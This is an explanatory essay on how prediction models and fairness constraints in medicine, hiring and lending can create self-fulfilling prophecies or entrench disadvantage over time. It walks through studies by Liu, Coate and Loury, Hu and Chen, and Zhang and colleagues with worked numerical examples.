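Hospitals use prediction models to decide whom to treat, and a model that passes accuracy checks can still cause serious harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit and treats only those who do not.

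Invented numbers can illustrate what happens to the model's accuracy. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. A model with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing.

| | Centre treats everyone | Centre treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
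| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than other patients. When their treatment is withheld, twenty more patients die within six months. This widens the difference the model predicted, so the model appears to have improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, the AUC of a harmful model sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The opposite mistake is possible too. If doctors give preventive drugs to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack and the drugs work, fewer of those patients have heart attacks. The AUC falls, and the hospital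 may withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Calibration is a better warning sign. In the example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survived, so a calibration check would reveal that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes. Either the treatment decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect.

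A hospital that retrains the model in response will remove the warning. The new model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is now correct, and the centre keeps withholding the therapy. In Perdomo's terms, this model is performatively stable. An auditor who checks it after retraining will find accurate predictions and a policy that seems to follow from them.

As with loans, whether the policy is harmful depends on how the decision affects people. Withholding the therapy does harm only because the therapy works on fast-growing tumours. If it only caused side effects in those patients, the same policy would have protected them from those effects. The danger for a disadvantaged group is greatest where its members have had poor care in the past. An accurate model will predict poor outcomes for them, and doctors may then withhold a treatment that would have helped.

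### Cashiers and their managers

A field study that involved no algorithm provides evidence that expectations about people's performance can affect that performance. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) followed 204 new cashiers in 34 shops of a French grocery chain over 4,371 working days. They classed 28% of the cashiers as minority workers because their names suggested North African or Sub-Saharan African origin.

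The cashiers worked under different managers on different days. A computer program set their shifts, and new cashiers could not state preferences, so which manager they got was close to random. The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort North African names together with words for bad employees. They then compared how each group's performance changed when a more biased manager was on duty. This separates the effect of bias from any tendency of biased managers to manage everyone worse.

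With a manager one standard deviation more biased, minority cashiers did worse relative to their colleagues in several ways:

- Their absence rate rose by about 1 percentage point, when the average for all cashiers was 1.6%.
- They scanned about 0.28 fewer items per minute, against an average of 18.5.
- They took about 1.2 seconds longer between customers, against an average of 29.
- On days when they came to work, they stayed about 3.3 minutes less.

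The managers do not seem to have been openly hostile. In a later survey, minority cashiers did not say that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse breaks. Biased managers assigned minority cashiers to cleaning less often, and the cashiers were slightly less likely to remember these managers. Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers mostly interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because only half the workers answered the survey.

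Across all days, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers, which put the average minority cashier at the 79th percentile of performance instead of the 53rd. Under biased managers, they served about as many customers as their colleagues. The bias therefore removed their lead, but it did not produce the poor record a biased manager might have expected. The estimate for unbiased managers is rough because it rests on about a tenth of the working days.

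Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants because it expected them to perform less well in its shops. That would explain why the minority cashiers it hired did so well under unbiased managers, but the researchers did not observe the hiring decisions. They also cannot fully rule out that earlier bad experiences with minority workers shaped the managers' attitudes, since the managers took the test on average 17 months after the period studied.

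The study shows that a performance record can depend on who was supervising. If the chain trained a hiring model on these records, the model could accurately predict how minority applicants would perform under the chain's current managers, most of whom were biased, and still underestimate how they would perform under unbiased ones. The study examined how managers treated people already hired, so it does not test whether a score or a fairness constraint entrenches disadvantage.

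## When equal selection rates lower a group's later scores

A lender can lower a group's average credit score by approving too many of its applicants, even if the lender knows every applicant's true score and approves the strongest first. This is because each default lowers the borrower's score and makes the next loan harder to get. Liu and colleagues built their 2018 model to work out when this happens.

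### The one-step model

The model covers a single round of decisions about two groups, a disadvantaged group A and a better-off group B. Each person has a credit score, and people with the same score have the same probability p of repaying, whichever group they belong to. A borrower's score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. Rejected applicants keep the score they had. The expected change for a borrower is

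Δ = p × (points gained by repaying) − (1 − p) × (points lost by defaulting).

The delayed impact of the lender's decisions on a group is the resulting change in the group's average score:

delayed impact = sum over all scores x of (share of the group with score x) × (share of those people selected) × Δ(x).

The average change in score is taken over the whole group, including rejected members, whose scores don't change. Liu and colleagues also apply the model to college admissions, where a student may graduate or drop out, and to advertising, where people who don't care for a product may like it less after seeing the ad. They model only one round of selection because they expect wider economic conditions to matter more than selection over longer periods, so their results don't show whether the harm lasts.

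### The outcome curve

In their simulation, Liu and colleagues assume that a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 150. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change is 75p − 150(1 − p), or 225p − 150, which is positive when p is above two thirds. The table applies this formula to the ten applicants from the earlier sections, with the lender always approving the strongest first.

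| Loans made | Repayment probability of the last borrower | Expected change for that borrower | Total change for the group | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | +63.75 | +63.75 | +6.4 |
| 2 | 0.85 | +41.25 | +105 | +10.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +18.75 | +123.75 | +12.4 |
| 4 | 0.65 | −3.75 | +120 | +12.0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | −26.25 | +93.75 | +9.4 |
| 6 | 0.45 | −48.75 | +45 | +4.5 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −71.25 | −26.25 | −2.6 |

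Plotting the last column against the selection rate gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. It starts at zero, rises as long as the next borrower can expect to gain, and then falls, because each new borrower is less likely to repay than the one before.

They divide the curve into regions by comparing each selection rate with the one an unconstrained profit-maximising lender would choose. Here that lender makes two loans, for an average gain of 10.5 points.

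- **Relative improvement** means that the group's average changes by more than it would under the unconstrained lender. This region runs from 20% up to a selection rate of about 46%, which the lender could reach by making four loans and holding a lottery for a fifth.
- **Relative harm** means that the average changes by less than it would under the unconstrained lender. It begins above 46%, so five loans are already too many. It also covers rates below 20%, where the lender makes too few.
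- **Active harm** means that the average falls. It begins at about 63%, between the sixth loan and the seventh.

The 40% quota from the earlier example falls in the region of relative improvement if the lender fills it with the four strongest applicants. The regions describe averages, so the fourth borrower can still expect to lose 3.75 points even though the group as a whole does better than it would without the quota.

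The order of the applicants never changes in this calculation. Liu and colleagues prove that, at any given selection rate, selecting the highest-scoring applicants gives both the highest profit and the best average outcome for the group, as long as profit and expected score change both rise with the score. Four loans to the strongest applicants add 120 points in total, while four loans at random would remove 150 and four loans to the weakest would remove 420. The outcome curve therefore shows the best average outcome any lender could achieve for the group at each rate. With seven loans, the harm comes from selecting too many people, not from choosing the wrong ones, so comparing the applicants' order with and without the constraint would not reveal the harm.

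### Why a lender would make seven loans

Without a fairness constraint, the lender would not make seven loans to this group. Liu and colleagues prove that an unconstrained profit-maximising lender never causes active harm if every loan it expects to profit from is also expected to raise the borrower's score. In the lending model, this means that the lender's loss from a default, divided by its gain from a repayment, must be larger than the same ratio for the borrower's score. Here the lender's ratio is 4 and the borrower's is 2. The lender therefore lends only when the probability of repayment is at least 0.8, and any loan with a probability above 0.67 raises the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues consider the condition natural because a lender loses the sum it lent when a borrower defaults and earns only the interest when one repays. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026),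 a survey, describes it as unexpected that short-term profit-seeking can benefit borrowers in this way.

Demographic parity changes the lender's calculation. It still wants the highest profit, but it must now use one selection rate for both groups. It will keep raising that rate as long as the following sum is positive:

(size of A) × (profit on the next applicant in A) + (size of B) × (profit on the next applicant in B).

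A lender will accept a loss in group A if doing so earns it more in group B. The larger group B is, the larger the loss per loan the lender will accept in group A.

Suppose the better-off group is more likely to repay than in the earlier examples. For every ten members, the repayment probabilities are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.87, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. With no constraint, the lender approves seven of these ten and two of the ten in the disadvantaged group. The table shows what the lender does under demographic parity.

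| Size of the better-off group compared with the disadvantaged group | Selection rate in both groups | Average score change in the disadvantaged group | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 30% | +12.4 | Relative improvement |
| 2 times | 40% | +12.0 | Relative improvement |
| 4 times | 50% | +9.4 | Relative harm |
| 7 times | 60% | +4.5 | Relative harm |
| 10 times | 70% | −2.6 | Active harm |

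In the last row, the lender loses an average of 2.25 on the seventh applicant in the disadvantaged group and earns an average of 0.25 on the seventh in the better-off group. There are ten such applicants in the better-off group for each one in the disadvantaged group, so the lender approves them all, because the 2.5 it earns on the ten exceeds the 2.25 it loses on the one.

Liu and colleagues prove the general versions of both halves of the table. Suppose the unconstrained lender selects a smaller share of A than of B, and selects few enough in A that more loans would raise A's average. Demographic parity then always brings relative improvement for some range of group sizes. But if the lender's preferred rate for B is higher than the rate at which active harm begins in A, parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough part of the population. In the example, these rates are 70% and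 63%, and parity causes active harm when A makes up less than a tenth of the population. The same reasoning gives the condition for relative harm, with a threshold of 46% instead of 63%.

The size of the group matters a great deal, even though it has nothing to do with how creditworthy its members are. The results also show that parity cannot actively harm A by lowering its average score if the lender's preferred rate for B is below 63%. The lender never raises the common rate above that preferred rate, because it would then lose money on the next applicant from either group.

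### Equal opportunity is usually gentler, but not always

Equal opportunity, as Liu and colleagues use it, requires the lender's loans to cover the same share of each group's expected repayments, meaning those expected if everyone in the group got a loan. That total is 5 for every ten members of the disadvantaged group and 8.32 for every ten of the better-off group. In the last row of the table, where the better-off group is ten times as large, the lender under equal opportunity still approves seven in ten of that group, which covers 77% of its expected repayments. Covering 77% in the disadvantaged group takes only about 5.2 loans for every ten applicants. The disadvantaged group's average score then rises by 8.5 points, which is less than the 10.5 it would gain with no constraint but much better than the fall of 2.6 under demographic parity.

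Liu and colleagues prove that this advantage holds more generally when three conditions are met:

- The two groups' scores have distributions of the same shape, with A's shifted downwards.
- The probability of repayment rises in a straight line with the score.
- The harm threshold is higher than the share of A's members who score above A's own average.

Under these conditions, there is a range of group sizes in which demographic parity causes active harm while equal opportunity raises A's scores, and wherever parity raises them, equal opportunity does too. This is because, with distributions like these, lending to the same share of repayers in both groups means lending to a smaller share of A than of B. The third condition is weak, since it fails only if lending to everyone in A with an above-average score would already lower the group's average.

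Outside these conditions, Liu and colleagues found cases in which equal opportunity causes harm and demographic parity brings improvement, and they conclude that neither is better in general. When group A is small and the lender is keen to lend to group B, equal opportunity can cause active harm for the same reason that parity does.

Equal opportunity can also fail in the opposite direction, by making the lender approve fewer people in A than it otherwise would. Demographic parity never does this to a group that already has the lower selection rate. One of Liu and colleagues' examples uses scores from 1 to 6, with repayment probability proportional to the score and a lender that breaks even at 4. Suppose 80% of A scores 5 and 20% scores 1, while 90% of B scores 5 and 10% scores 3. The unconstrained lender approves everyone with a 5, which is 80% of A and 90% of B. Because the people it rejects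 in A would rarely have repaid, those it approves account for 95% of A's expected repayments, compared with 94% of B's. A is therefore the favoured group under equal opportunity. If A is also the smaller group, the cheapest way to close the gap is to reject some of its good applicants, which lowers A's selection rate to just under 79%. This can happen when a group is divided between strong applicants and very weak ones.

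### The simulation with credit scores

Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had prepared for their study of equal opportunity. They used the records of white non-Hispanic and Black people and set the population shares at 82% and 18%. They took the distribution of scores and the repayment rate at each score from the data.

They estimated repayment rates separately for each group because the data did not fit the model's assumption that people with the same score repay equally often. In their work on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues sorted the same scores into ten classes and found that Black individuals repaid less often than white individuals in the same class. Almost half of the Black individuals were in the bottom two classes, while the white population was spread almost evenly over all ten.

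The first of the simulation's two lenders loses 4 times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%. With this lender, demographic parity caused active harm, meaning that the Black group's average score fell. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending produced similar changes in that score, and neither lowered it. For the white group, the lender's profit curve kept almost the same shape under each rule, but total profit was lower under demographic parity and equal opportunity. The model also implies that demographic parity could not have lowered the white group's average score. When a lender approves a smaller share of a group than it would prefer, it makes fewer beneficial loans, so the group's average score still rises, but by less.

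The second lender loses 10 times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment, so it breaks even when about 91% of borrowers repay. With this lender, none of the three rules caused active harm to the Black group. A stricter lender approves fewer people in both groups, so the shared approval rate under parity is also lower.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

Only the scores and repayment rates in this simulation come from real data. Liu and colleagues assumed the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150, so the simulation shows what would happen if loans changed scores by those amounts. It does not show that demographic parity has ever lowered anyone's credit score.

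The result depends on the assumed score changes. Among the ten applicants, if a repayment adds 37.5 points instead of 75, four loans leave the group's average unchanged and a fifth lowers it. If a repayment adds 150 points, seven loans raise the average by 31.5 points and two loans raise it by 24, so the seven loans that caused active harm at 75 points now bring relative improvement. Using the same data, Valdrighi and colleagues' selective-labels study moves a borrower up one score class after a repayment and down one after a default, so a loan benefits, on average, anyone more likely than not to repay. Liu has published the code for the original simulation as *delayedimpact*, so anyone can rerun it with other values.

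The simulation also treats a default on any account as a default on the new loan, although Hardt and colleagues had pointed out that borrowers default on new loans far less often. A borrower with a score of 620 can expect to gain 34.5 points from a loan at the 18% default rate for any account, but 70.5 points at the 2% rate for new loans. Someone who falls behind on an old credit card would lose points whether or not they got the new loan. The simulation therefore probably overstates the harm from lending, although nobody knows by how much, because the 2% rate comes only from people lenders chose to lend to.

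Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, question how the model handles rejected applicants. They note that the lender in the model loses nothing by refusing people who would have repaid, and that going without a loan could cause an applicant further financial trouble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that being refused credit can lower a score, but say the effect is small compared with that of a default.

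Even a moderate effect of rejection would matter, because most of a disadvantaged group's applicants are rejected. Suppose each rejection lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, a value *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* uses in some of its simulations. Two loans then lower the ten applicants' average by 29.5 points, seven lower it by 17.6, and six lower it least. Because every option lowers the average, "active harm" no longer separates good policies from bad ones, but seven loans do less damage than the unconstrained lender's choice. Liu and colleagues allow for an effect of rejection in a version of the model, but their results carry over to that version only if the unconstrained lender does not lower the group's average.

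### When the same constraints help

A constraint that raises the selection rate helps when the lender would otherwise select too few people. For example, the stricter of the two simulated lenders, which loses 10 on a default, would approve only the strongest of the ten disadvantaged applicants, for an average gain of 6.4 points. It would approve four in ten of the better-off group. If the better-off group is ten times as large, demographic parity leads this lender to approve three in ten of both groups, and the disadvantaged group gains 12.4 points, the most any selection rate can give it. With the more lenient lender, the same rule and the same applicants produced active harm.

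A lender may also select too few people from A because it underestimates their scores. Liu and colleagues prove that systematic underestimation reduces selection from A both without a constraint and under demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. Suppose the original lender underestimates each of the ten applicants' probability of repaying by 0.10. Without a constraint, it makes one loan instead of two. Five loans would raise the group's average score by 9.4 points, compared with 6.4 for one loan, so they would now bring relative improvement. They counted as relative harm when the lender judged the group correctly. The risk of active harm also falls. When the better-off group is ten times as large, the lender makes six loans instead of seven because it expects to lose too much on the seventh, and the group's average rises by 4.5 points instead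 of falling.

Lenders do not necessarily underestimate a disadvantaged group. In the 2003 data, Black borrowers repaid less often than white borrowers with the same score. A lender that read the score the same way for both groups would therefore have overestimated Black applicants' likelihood of repaying and lent them too much. But the repayment records measure default on any account, and they may reflect hardships that have little to do with how a person would handle a particular loan.

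Valdrighi and colleagues make a different case for lending to more people. They ask whether giving more weight to fairness might also benefit the lender once scores have changed and the same people apply again. Lending to an applicant exactly at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and they return as a profitable customer. If they default, their score falls and the lender can reject them next time at no further cost. So a lender that counts only gains and losses on the loans it makes can do better in the second round by lending slightly below its break-even point, as long as repaying raises a borrower's score at all.

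They tested this on the same credit data with 500,000 simulated applicants, 88% of them white and 12% Black. A default removed 150 points and a rejection 50. Their fairness measure was the rejection rate of the worse-off group, which a lender can improve without rejecting anyone else. They compared policies with fairness weights from 0 (profit only) to 1 (fairness only). When a repayment added 37.5, 75 or 150 points, every weight below about 0.09, 0.19 or 0.27 respectively was a poor choice, because some fairer policy was better for the lender or the worse-off group and worse for neither. At those weights the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 620, 580 or 550, while the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same.

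This supports lending to more Black applicants, but not equal selection rates. When Valdrighi and colleagues measured fairness by the gap between the two groups' rejection rates, the lender closed part of the gap by rejecting more white applicants. With a weight on fairness near 0.4, their cutoff rose from about 600 to 700. The loss on the white majority outweighed the gain on the Black minority, and the lender's later results were best with no weight on fairness.

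A lender's results can also improve while borrowers become worse off. In another of their simulations, scores could only fall, and the lender's loss counted both loans that defaulted and rejections of people who would have repaid. Giving fairness a small weight made the lender's later decisions more accurate while Black applicants became less likely to repay. Borrowers who had defaulted now had lower scores, so more of the lender's rejections were correct. The apparent benefit disappeared when the lender counted only gains and losses on loans it had made.

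### Aiming at the outcome directly

A lender can narrow the gap in selection rates without closing it. Liu and colleagues show that strengthening a penalty on this gap moves the lender gradually from its unconstrained choice to exact parity. In the example where parity leads to seven loans, a weak enough penalty would stop the lender at three, the best number for the group. But a developer can't tell when to stop by looking at the gap, because it keeps shrinking long after additional loans have begun to hurt the group.

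Liu and colleagues therefore propose dropping the comparison between groups. The lender would choose the selection rate that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on how much profit it gives up. It would lend from the highest score down until the group stops gaining or the lender reaches its limit. For the ten applicants, the lender can make the third loan by giving up 0.25 of its profit of 1, which brings the group to the top of the outcome curve. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) similarly constrains a model's delayed impact during training, instead of a parity statistic. Both methods need a reliable estimate of how a decision changes a person's later score, which Liu and colleagues had to assume in their simulation.

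## Whether disadvantage persists over many rounds

In the one-step model, a lender's decisions can lower a group's average score, but the next round might undo the damage. Disadvantage is entrenched only if the gap between groups lasts, and that depends on how each round of decisions changes the people who apply in the next.

A group's qualification rate, α, is the share of its members who would have the good outcome if selected. Let F be the rule that turns one round's rate into the next:

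next α = F(α).

A rate is an equilibrium if it stays the same from one round to the next, so that F(α) = α. It is stable if a group that moves slightly away from it returns, which happens when the slope of F there is between −1 and 1. For example, if 80% of qualified members stay qualified each round and 20% of unqualified members become qualified, then F(α) = 0.2 + 0.6α and the equilibrium is 50%. A group that has dropped to 30% moves back toward 50%, reaching 38%, then 42.8%, then 45.7%.

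A gap between two groups can last because their conditions differ. If one group has better schools, for example, the two may settle at different equilibria. A temporary intervention then has only a temporary effect unless it changes those conditions. But groups in identical conditions can also remain unequal if F has more than one stable equilibrium. In that case, a single large intervention might close the gap permanently.

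### Two beliefs that both come true

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built a model of hiring that can have several stable equilibria. Every worker wants a demanding job, but only those who have already paid for training can do it. Training costs vary among workers but have the same distribution in both groups. Employers see a worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, but not whether the worker trained.

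In the simplest version of the model, suppose the job is worth 100 to a worker and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 across workers. Half of trained workers pass the test and the other half get an unclear result. A quarter of untrained workers get an unclear result and the rest fail. An employer gains 1 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses 3 by giving it to an untrained one, so it gives the job only to workers who are at least 75% likely to have trained.

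| | Employers accept unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of the job without training | 25% | 0% |
| Value of training to a worker | 75 | 50 |
| Share of workers who train | 75% | 50% |
| Share of unclear results that come from trained workers | 86% | 67% |

Employers who accept unclear results are right to do so, because 86% is above the 75% they need, and employers who reject them are also right, because 67% is below it. If employers accept unclear results from the majority and reject them from the minority, 81% of majority workers and 25% of minority workers get the job. Both beliefs are stable, since a small error in either would not change an employer's decision.

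This is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's full sense because these employers make the group less qualified, whereas the vendor who picked weak applicants changed only the group's record. No employer can end this pattern alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

### How a quota can make training less worthwhile

Now suppose the government requires equal selection rates, and the minority makes up 10% of workers.

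1. Employers have to close a gap between 81% and 25%. Accepting the minority's unclear results raises its rate only to 62.5%.
2. They can close the rest by accepting minority workers who failed the test, or by rejecting majority workers with unclear results. Each failed worker they accept costs them 3. To narrow the gap by the same amount from the other side, they would have to reject nine majority workers, at a total cost of about 3.9. They therefore accept half of the minority workers who fail.
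3. An untrained minority worker now has a 62.5% chance of the job, compared with 100% for a trained one. Training is worth only 37.5, down from 50, so the share of the minority that trains falls from 50% to 37.5%.
4. With fewer trained workers to choose from, employers must accept 60% of those who fail. The share that trains drops to 30%, then to 27%, and settles at 25%.

Coate and Loury call the result a patronizing equilibrium. Both groups get the job at the same rate, 81%, but among workers who get it, 92% of the majority can do it, compared with 31% of the minority. If the government repealed the quota, employers would go back to rejecting minority workers with unclear results, and the minority would lose its gains in jobs.

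The quota also permits an unstable equilibrium in which 75% of each group trains. If the minority's share fell to 74%, employers would accept about 4% of its failed workers, and only 72% of the minority would train in the next round.

Both the steps in this example and the general proof require the minority to be small enough. In the example, once the minority makes up more than 12.5% of workers, rejecting majority workers with unclear results becomes the more profitable way to comply.

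### When a quota ends the stereotype

A quota changes the minority's incentive to train in two opposite ways. Training becomes more valuable when employers accept minority workers with unclear test results, and less valuable when they accept those who fail. Suppose the job is worth 60 instead of 100, employers gain 3 from a trained worker and lose 4 on an untrained one, and the minority makes up 5% of workers. Without a quota, 45% of the majority and 30% of the minority train. To meet a quota, employers accept the minority's unclear results and need to accept only 21% of its failures, so the incentive to train increases overall. The share of the minority that trains rises over successive rounds to 35%, 38% and 40%, and continues toward 45%. Once it passes 40%, employers would accept the minority's unclear results even without the quota, so the government could repeal it.

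Coate and Loury prove that a quota ends the stereotype whenever a stricter standard always lowers the share of workers who get the job, after allowing for its effect on training. As a rough guide, they expect this when the test is a weak indicator of who trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. Their paper has no data on how often either condition holds.

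*Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) reports laboratory experiments that easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears, but not the patronizing one. Participants invested more than the theory predicted. Carlin, Kidd and Pot attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed result. In Coate and Loury's example, training guarantees the job under a patronizing quota, so real workers might also train more than one would expect from average gains alone.

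Hiring preferences can widen a gap in skills even when employers hold no false stereotype. If one group has higher training costs and employers already use lenient standards for both groups, a modest preference for the disadvantaged group reduces its training and increases the other group's. Coate and Loury therefore think it is generally better to pay disadvantaged workers a bonus for getting the job than to pay employers to hire them. The bonus makes training worth more whatever standard employers use, unless they hire nobody from the group, in which case no one expects to collect it.

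### A parity rule that makes itself unnecessary

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reached a more hopeful result by modelling the labour market in two stages. When workers enter the market, a parity rule requires firms to hire the same share of each group. Workers later move to a permanent market, where firms have no such rule and hire people with good records.

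When workers enter the labor market, firms see how much each has invested in education and set a separate minimum for each group. Workers who can afford to reach the minimum do so, and the rest invest nothing and never get a skilled job. Once hired, workers decide how much effort to make, and firms keep track of the results. A group's reputation is the share of all its members who have recently produced good results. A better reputation makes education cheaper for the group's later members. Hu and Chen base this assumption on research about unequal access to resources.

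The disadvantaged group starts with a lower minimum because education costs its members more, so its entrants are less likely to be qualified. But ability has the same distribution in both groups, and the parity rule makes firms take equally able people from each. In the model, the gap in job results is then smaller than the gap in qualifications that caused it. The groups' reputations move closer together, then their education costs, then the qualifications of their next entrants. If each round left 60% of the gap in place, a gap of 20 percentage points would shrink to less than 2 after five rounds. Eventually firms hire equal shares of both groups even without a rule requiring it.

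Hu and Chen also prove that if firms want more skilled workers than they can find and wages are already at their maximum, some workers end up better off than under hiring that ignores group membership, and none end up worse off. The majority workers who lose entry jobs under parity would not have met the permanent market's standard. This result applies to the final equilibrium, and Hu and Chen do not claim that the path to it is fair. The proof also assumes that a gap in reputation never produces a larger gap in qualifications. If a small difference in reputation had a large effect on education, the groups might not converge.

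This result differs from the patronizing equilibrium because Hu and Chen's firms see workers' investment directly. They can lower the minimum they require, but they hire only workers who meet it. The group can then catch up as the cost of education falls. Coate and Loury's employers cannot see training, so a lower standard lets untrained workers into the job and weakens the incentive to train. Training costs in their model also never change.

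Which assumption fits better depends on the job. An employer can check a degree or a licence, but Coate and Loury have in mind qualities that are harder to check, such as how hard someone worked at school. What happens after hiring also matters. In their model, unqualified workers who get the job receive its full value, while in Hu and Chen's they must keep producing good results. A quota for entry-level jobs therefore seems less likely to discourage training if later promotion depends on performance.

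### Whether selection helps people or makes them complacent

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, leave people's motives out of the model and summarise their reactions in four transition probabilities for each group. T₀₀ and T₀₁ are the probabilities that an unqualified person becomes qualified after a rejection and after an acceptance. T₁₀ and T₁₁ are the probabilities that a qualified person stays qualified after a rejection and after an acceptance. The next qualification rate is

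next α = (1 − α) × g₀ + α × g₁,

where g₀ is the average of T₀₀ and T₀₁, weighted by the shares of unqualified people the institution rejects and accepts, and g₁ is the corresponding average for qualified people. In each round, the institution chooses the cutoffs that bring the most immediate profit, with or without a fairness constraint.

Acceptance can give people a leg up, for instance by providing money or experience, so that T₀₁ and T₁₁ are higher than T₀₀ and T₁₀. It can also make them complacent, so that they are lower. Suppose a constraint leads a lender to accept 80% of a group's qualified applicants instead of 60%, and 40% of its unqualified applicants instead of 20%. If those shares then stay fixed, the group settles at these rates:

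| | T₀₀ | T₀₁ | T₁₀ | T₁₁ | Qualification rate before the constraint | Qualification rate with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance gives a leg up | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 39% | 53% |
| Acceptance breeds complacency | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 48% | 39% |

The same change in lending raises the group's long-run rate by 14 percentage points in one case and lowers it by 9 in the other.

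In the full model, the cutoffs change as the groups do. Zhang and colleagues compare cases with a single equilibrium. In one set of these cases, the groups react differently to decisions, but their equally qualified members have the same distribution of scores. If acceptance helps people in both groups improve, demographic parity and equal opportunity never widen the long-run gap and usually narrow it. If acceptance makes people complacent, both constraints either widen the gap or leave it unchanged. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other in either case.

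Different results follow when the groups react in the same way but their scores differ. Suppose qualified people score alike in both groups, while unqualified people in group b tend to score lower than those in group a. The lender can then identify unqualified people more easily in group b, so fewer of them get a loan that would have helped them improve, and group b ends up with the lower qualification rate. If acceptance helps people improve and the lender gains enough from good loans, equal opportunity always narrows this gap. Demographic parity may narrow the gap, close it, or leave group b with the higher rate.

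Imposing either demographic parity or equal opportunity can even create a gap in qualification rates between two groups that would otherwise reach the same rate. This happens whenever equally qualified members of the two groups have different distributions of scores.

Sometimes no choice of cutoffs can make the groups equal. With the leg-up probabilities in the table, the group's equilibrium rate would be 20% if the lender rejected everyone and 75% if it accepted everyone. If the other group's rate could not fall below 80%, some gap would remain under any lending policy. Zhang and colleagues propose changing the transition probabilities instead, for example by training borrowers. Raising any of the four probabilities always raises the group's equilibrium rate.

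### What the simulations add

Zhang and colleagues ran their model on the FICO credit data, assuming that acceptance improves borrowers' chances of being qualified later. When Black and white borrowers had the same transition probabilities, demographic parity generally brought their repayment rates together. Equal opportunity was less reliable: if qualified people who were rejected seldom stayed qualified, the gap grew as loans became more helpful to unqualified people. The gap was larger when the researchers gave Black borrowers worse transition probabilities.

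They also simulated decisions about jailing defendants, using records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. A lower cutoff here means jailing more people. They tried 125 sets of transition probabilities for each kind of reaction. When jail reduced reoffending, the reoffending rate kept swinging back and forth in 29% of the sets. In the rest, it settled, and a lower cutoff reduced reoffending. When jail increased reoffending, the rate settled in every set, and a higher cutoff reduced reoffending in 99% of them. When jail had opposite effects on people who would and would not have reoffended, neither raising nor lowering the cutoff reliably reduced reoffending.

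Both simulations start from real data, but Zhang and colleagues chose the transition probabilities. The results therefore show how much the outcomes depend on people's reactions, but not how borrowers or defendants actually react.

### People who respond to the policy or leave

In a 2020 model by Lydia Liu, lead author of the one-step model, and colleagues, people see the institution's current policy and invest in becoming qualified if doing so would leave them better off. Zhang and colleagues point out that such models leave out the effect of a person's earlier qualifications. Someone who has just lost a job may find it harder to qualify than someone still working, even under the same policy. People also need to know the policy to invest rationally, and applicants seldom know a lender's cutoff.

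People may also stop applying. Xueru Zhang and co-authors modelled this in 2019, with people leaving at random in response to the decisions they experience. Random departures shrink a group without changing its mix of strong and weak applicants, but they can still make a constraint more harmful. In the lending example from the previous section, demographic parity lowered the disadvantaged group's average score when the group made up less than a tenth of the population. A group above that threshold could fall below it if enough of its members stopped applying.

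### Lending at a loss to close the gap

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) also makes a case for lending below the break-even point, but over many rounds. It argues that much of the conflict between fairness and profit comes from looking only one round ahead. Its fairness constraint limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the lender's decisions have taken effect. In a single round, meeting a strict limit can cost the lender nearly all of its profit, even if the groups' scores start out almost identical.

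One proposal for lending over many rounds is to lend to everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise, including people on whom the lender expects to lose money at first. The applicant among the ten with a repayment probability of 0.75 is one such person, because the lender breaks even at 0.8 but a borrower's score rises on average when the probability is above two thirds. As these borrowers repay, their scores rise towards the maximum and the lender recovers its early losses.

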